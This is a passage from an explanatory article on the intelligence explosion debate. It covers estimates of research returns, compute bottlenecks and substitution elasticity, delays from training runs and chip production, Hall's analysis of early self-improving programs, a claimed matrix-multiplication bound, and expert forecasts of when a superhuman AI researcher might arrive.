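Even that range understates the uncertainty. The analysis measured research effort by the number of researchers, whose average quality may have changed as the field grew. It also measured how efficiently programs can be trained, whereas the example depends on how efficiently they run. And image recognition is not what AI companies mainly work on now. Preliminary work at Epoch AI suggested that *r* for language models is at least as high, which supports the case for an explosion but doesn't settle it.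 *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the disagreement among experts to a lack of strong evidence, because the studies so far have used flawed data and models.

Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes a more pessimistic 2026 analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. They also estimated a model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't show that *r* is below 1, since ideas can get harder to find while progress accelerates. Rising costs are also a bigger problem for a company that has to hire every extra researcher than for one whose software gains let it run more AI researchers on the same chips.

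### Can more researchers make up for scarce compute?

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes chips. Eth and Davidson estimate that the chips used to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. All these copies would need chips for their experiments, but there would be no more chips than before. The first models able to do AI research might also be very slow. If one needed thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, even ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

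Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how well one input can replace another. When σ is 1 or more, extra labour can keep raising output even if compute stays fixed. When σ is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on output, however many researchers there are. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that an intelligence explosion requires compute and labour to be good enough substitutes, and AI to improve faster than new ideas get harder to find.

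In a standard formula that gives labour and compute equal weight, multiplying labour by *L* multiplies the pace of research by

(½*L*^ρ + ½)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

| Elasticity σ | Pace with 100 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.45 | 1.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 0.87 | 6.8 times | about 100 times |
| 1 | 10 times | no limit |
| 2 | about 30 times | no limit |

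Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in the US economy mostly fall between 0.45 and 0.87. Values in this range rule out endless acceleration on a fixed supply of chips, and people often cite them as evidence against an explosion. But at the top of the range, research could still run up to 100 times as fast. AI research may also differ a lot from the average business.

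*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* tried to measure σ for AI research directly, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Compute and labour were good substitutes in its baseline model but poor substitutes in a second model, which accounted for full-scale experiments becoming more expensive as leading AI models grow. Four companies over ten years provide very little data, so it isn't surprising that the result depends on which of the two models is used.

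Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have historically reduced the computing power experiments need, so a fixed stock of chips could run more and more of them. This works if small experiments reliably show what will happen in large models. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from much smaller runs, which suggests that they sometimes do. But if a new idea has to be tried at nearly full size, tests need more computing power with each generation of models, and the software gains may only offset that increase.

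This also changes how high *r* has to be for progress to accelerate. Suppose σ is 1, labour and compute count equally, and researchers and compute grew at similar rates in the years used to estimate *r*. If AI then doubles the number of researchers but not the number of experiments, effective research effort rises by only 41% (a factor of √2). Progress would accelerate only if *r* were above 2, and the estimate for image recognition is 1.4. If better software also doubles the number of useful experiments, the threshold goes back to 1, and an *r* of 1.4 is enough. So people who agree on the measured value of *r* can still reasonably disagree about whether an explosion will happen.

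The newest evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated how much faster the researchers must have become. A model's capability depends on both training compute and software. If both had been contributing equally and only software sped up, software progress would have to triple in pace for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for some uncertainty.

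She then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally (σ = 1). Software progress would rise only as the square root of labour, so researchers would have to be four to nine times as productive. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises her estimate to about ten times. This is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, although those reports are weak evidence.

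If Cotra is right, scarce compute already slows research considerably, since researchers who work ten times as fast have only doubled the pace of progress. But the slowdown must be less severe than a σ of 0.45 would imply. With equal weights, software progress would then be at most 1.8 times as fast, however much AI helped, and Cotra's range starts at two. This is some evidence against the most severe version of the bottleneck, though a different weighting could change the result.

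According to Mowshowitz, METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this, so outsiders can't tell how far ahead METR could look. A bottleneck that starts to matter at five times the old pace might not be visible at twice the old pace.

### Training runs, chips and real-world tests

Training a leading model can take months. If every improvement needed a new three-month run, there could be at most four rounds a year, however quickly the AI researchers worked. Eth and Davidson answer that more efficient training could shorten the runs. A 16-fold gain in efficiency would cut a 90-day run to less than six days if effective compute stayed the same. Developers who also wanted more effective compute would have to accept a longer run. They could, for example, train with four times as much effective compute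 in about three weeks.

Better prompts, better tools and extra training at the end can improve an existing model without a new full training run. Eth and Davidson report that one such technique often improves performance on particular tasks by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. Training time therefore delays improvement now, but the delay will probably shrink as software gets better.

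Chip production is harder to speed up. A silicon wafer typically spends around three months in an advanced factory, and building a new factory takes years. These delays are much better established than any estimate of *r*, because manufacturers have decades of experience with them. But a software explosion wouldn't have to wait for new chips. Chip production would matter most if the software loop faded, because AI progress would then depend mainly on how quickly companies could add compute.

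Real-world work is harder to test than benchmark tasks, which a computer can usually grade. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares popular forecasts with data on how people use AI inside OpenAI and Google. Many of these forecasts extrapolate the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. Naam found that the tasks AI could handle in real research were much shorter than the forecasts assumed. The length of the tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability at OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

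A few months at one company is a short record, but it is a good reason to be careful with forecasts based on benchmarks and with METR's estimate.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes the opposite view of how hard AI research is to check. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he cites AI's rapid progress in fields where computers can verify the answer. He thinks AI research is surprisingly similar to the kind of mathematics AI is already good at, where enormous persistence turns up many fairly easy discoveries. He expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

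The comparison works well for some parts of AI research. A program can check within minutes whether a kernel runs faster. The comparison works less well for choosing a large model's training data, where the results may take months and may not show which choice was responsible. Small experiments would help here too, if their results carry over to large models.

### Why earlier programs ran out of steam

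Programmers tried to build self-improving AI for decades before language models, and failed so consistently that many called the idea the "bootstrap fallacy". In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) considered whether it really is a fallacy. His main examples are Eurisko and its predecessor AM, which Lenat wrote in the 1970s to look for interesting mathematical concepts.

AM worked by making small changes to short programs that represented concepts. A small change to a short program has a reasonable chance of producing something meaningful, but the number of possible programs grows exponentially with length. With 50 possible instructions, there are about 300 million programs of five instructions and about 10¹⁷ programs of ten, and hardly any of the longer ones do anything useful. Hall says that AM, Eurisko and later programs that evolved code all hit this limit.

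He also describes a more general argument that a system can learn quickly only if it favours some kinds of explanation over others before it sees the evidence. A stronger bias speeds up learning where the bias is right, but makes the system more likely to get stuck where the bias is wrong. If this holds for every learner, none can be both fast and fully general.

Hall didn't think these arguments ruled out open-ended self-improvement. Evolution faces the same growing search and, by these arguments, should have stopped at single-celled life. It didn't, so something about the way genes build bodies must keep the search manageable as organisms become more complex. Similarly, individual scientists get stuck in mistaken ways of thinking, but a scientific community contains people with different biases, some of whom will be right. Hall saw no upper limit on what such a community could learn.

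Hall concluded that unlimited self-improvement was possible, but only for a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. He expected this to make any takeoff slower than people feared. Some of his reasons have not held up. He thought the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", but AI became good at programming early. He also thought that running a single human-level AI would take one of the world's best supercomputers, but companies run huge numbers of copies at once.

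Language models have also made the search problem much less severe, because they suggest changes based on what has worked in human programs. AlphaEvolve, for example, needed thousands of suggestions where FunSearch needed millions. But they help most where the solution resembles something people have already written. It is less clear whether AI has the variety that Hall considered essential, since a million copies of one model are likely to share its blind spots.

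### A proven limit on matrix multiplication

Neural networks do most of their calculation by multiplying matrices, so a faster method could in principle speed up AI. The ordinary method takes about *n*³ operations for two *n*-by-*n* matrices, so doubling *n* multiplies the work by eight. Strassen's 1969 method lowered the exponent to about 2.81, so doubling *n* multiplies the work by only seven. By 1990 mathematicians had lowered the exponent to 2.376. Over the next 34 years they lowered it only to 2.371, although many believed it could be brought down to 2.

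*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, November 2026) describes two results that settled how efficiently very large matrices can be multiplied. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, which outside researchers have since proved independently. On 24 November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no method can do better. Doubling the size of very large matrices therefore multiplies the computation needed by at least about 4.8, even for a far more intelligent AI.

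Past progress was a bad guide to both results. In 2024, someone estimating the returns to research on this problem would have seen 34 years of work produce almost nothing, and might have concluded that only tiny gains were left. Someone who extrapolated from the big drop in October would have been wrong by the end of November. An estimate of *r* from past research has the same weakness, because it describes how human researchers did on one part of a problem. A different improver may do much better on the next part or get stuck.

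The exponent is a poor guide to practical speed because it describes only how the number of operations grows for very large matrices. If a method with an exponent of 2.25 needed 1,000 times as many operations as Strassen's on the smallest matrices because of overheads, it would be faster only for matrices with more than about 240,000 rows. If it needed a million times as many, the matrices would have to have about 58 billion rows, making them far too large for any computer to store. This is why the earlier methods with exponents near 2.37 have never been useful in practice.

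So the proof does little to limit how fast AI can run. AlphaEvolve made one of Google's kernels 23% faster without changing the exponent. Developers can also use less precise numbers, skip multiplications by zero or design networks that need fewer multiplications. Nobody has proved a useful lower bound on the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, which is the limit that matters most here. That minimum may be only slightly below what companies now use, or it may be a tiny fraction of it.

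### Two forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, expects none of these limits to prevent very rapid progress soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would choose to do its research alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

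The first forecast doesn't depend much on an explosion. Several of their methods extend recent trends and leave out further speed-up from automation. Extending the growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try, gives a date before the end of 2027. Extending the trend in staff's self-reported productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to cases that match a 1.7-fold AI speed-up in November 2026, gives a median of February 2027, or somewhat later if AI's contribution in May was only 1.2-fold.

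The agreement between these methods is less reassuring because several of them rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own data. Before METR's report, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. Either the group's model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high. The group has mostly assumed that its model was wrong. That is probably right, but it relies heavily on a report whose best evidence isn't public.

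Mowshowitz is slightly more cautious in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at not far below 50%, and notes that a lack of research taste is widely seen as the main thing still holding AI back.

What happens after that point depends much more on *r* and on compute. In Patel's (2026) interview *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives more than a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about 20%. Erdil thinks they differ mainly over the chance of a software-only explosion, in which AI keeps finding better ways to use a fixed pool of compute and data until it has made perhaps ten years of progress in six months. He doesn't think the evidence justifies more than a 10–20%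 chance of this within three years.

They could disagree this much even if they expected AI to take over AI research at the same time. Suppose both gave that a 75% chance of happening before 2029. If one thought an explosion was 70% likely if AI did take over, and the other thought it was 25% likely, their overall estimates would be about 53% and 19%. The 70% and 25% figures are invented, but neither seems unreasonable given how little anyone knows about *r* and σ.

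Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Full automation is a broader milestone than automating AI research, so the two forecasts differ by less than the gap between their dates. His expectations have also changed a lot since April 2025, when he and Tamay Besiroglu appeared on a Dwarkesh Podcast episode that put artificial general intelligence another three decades away.

Kokotajlo thinks the current weaknesses of AI, such as needing far more data than people do, will disappear once AI research speeds up. Erdil is less confident in that speed-up, so he has more reason to expect the weaknesses to last. By 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control a robot that folds laundry about as fast as a person.
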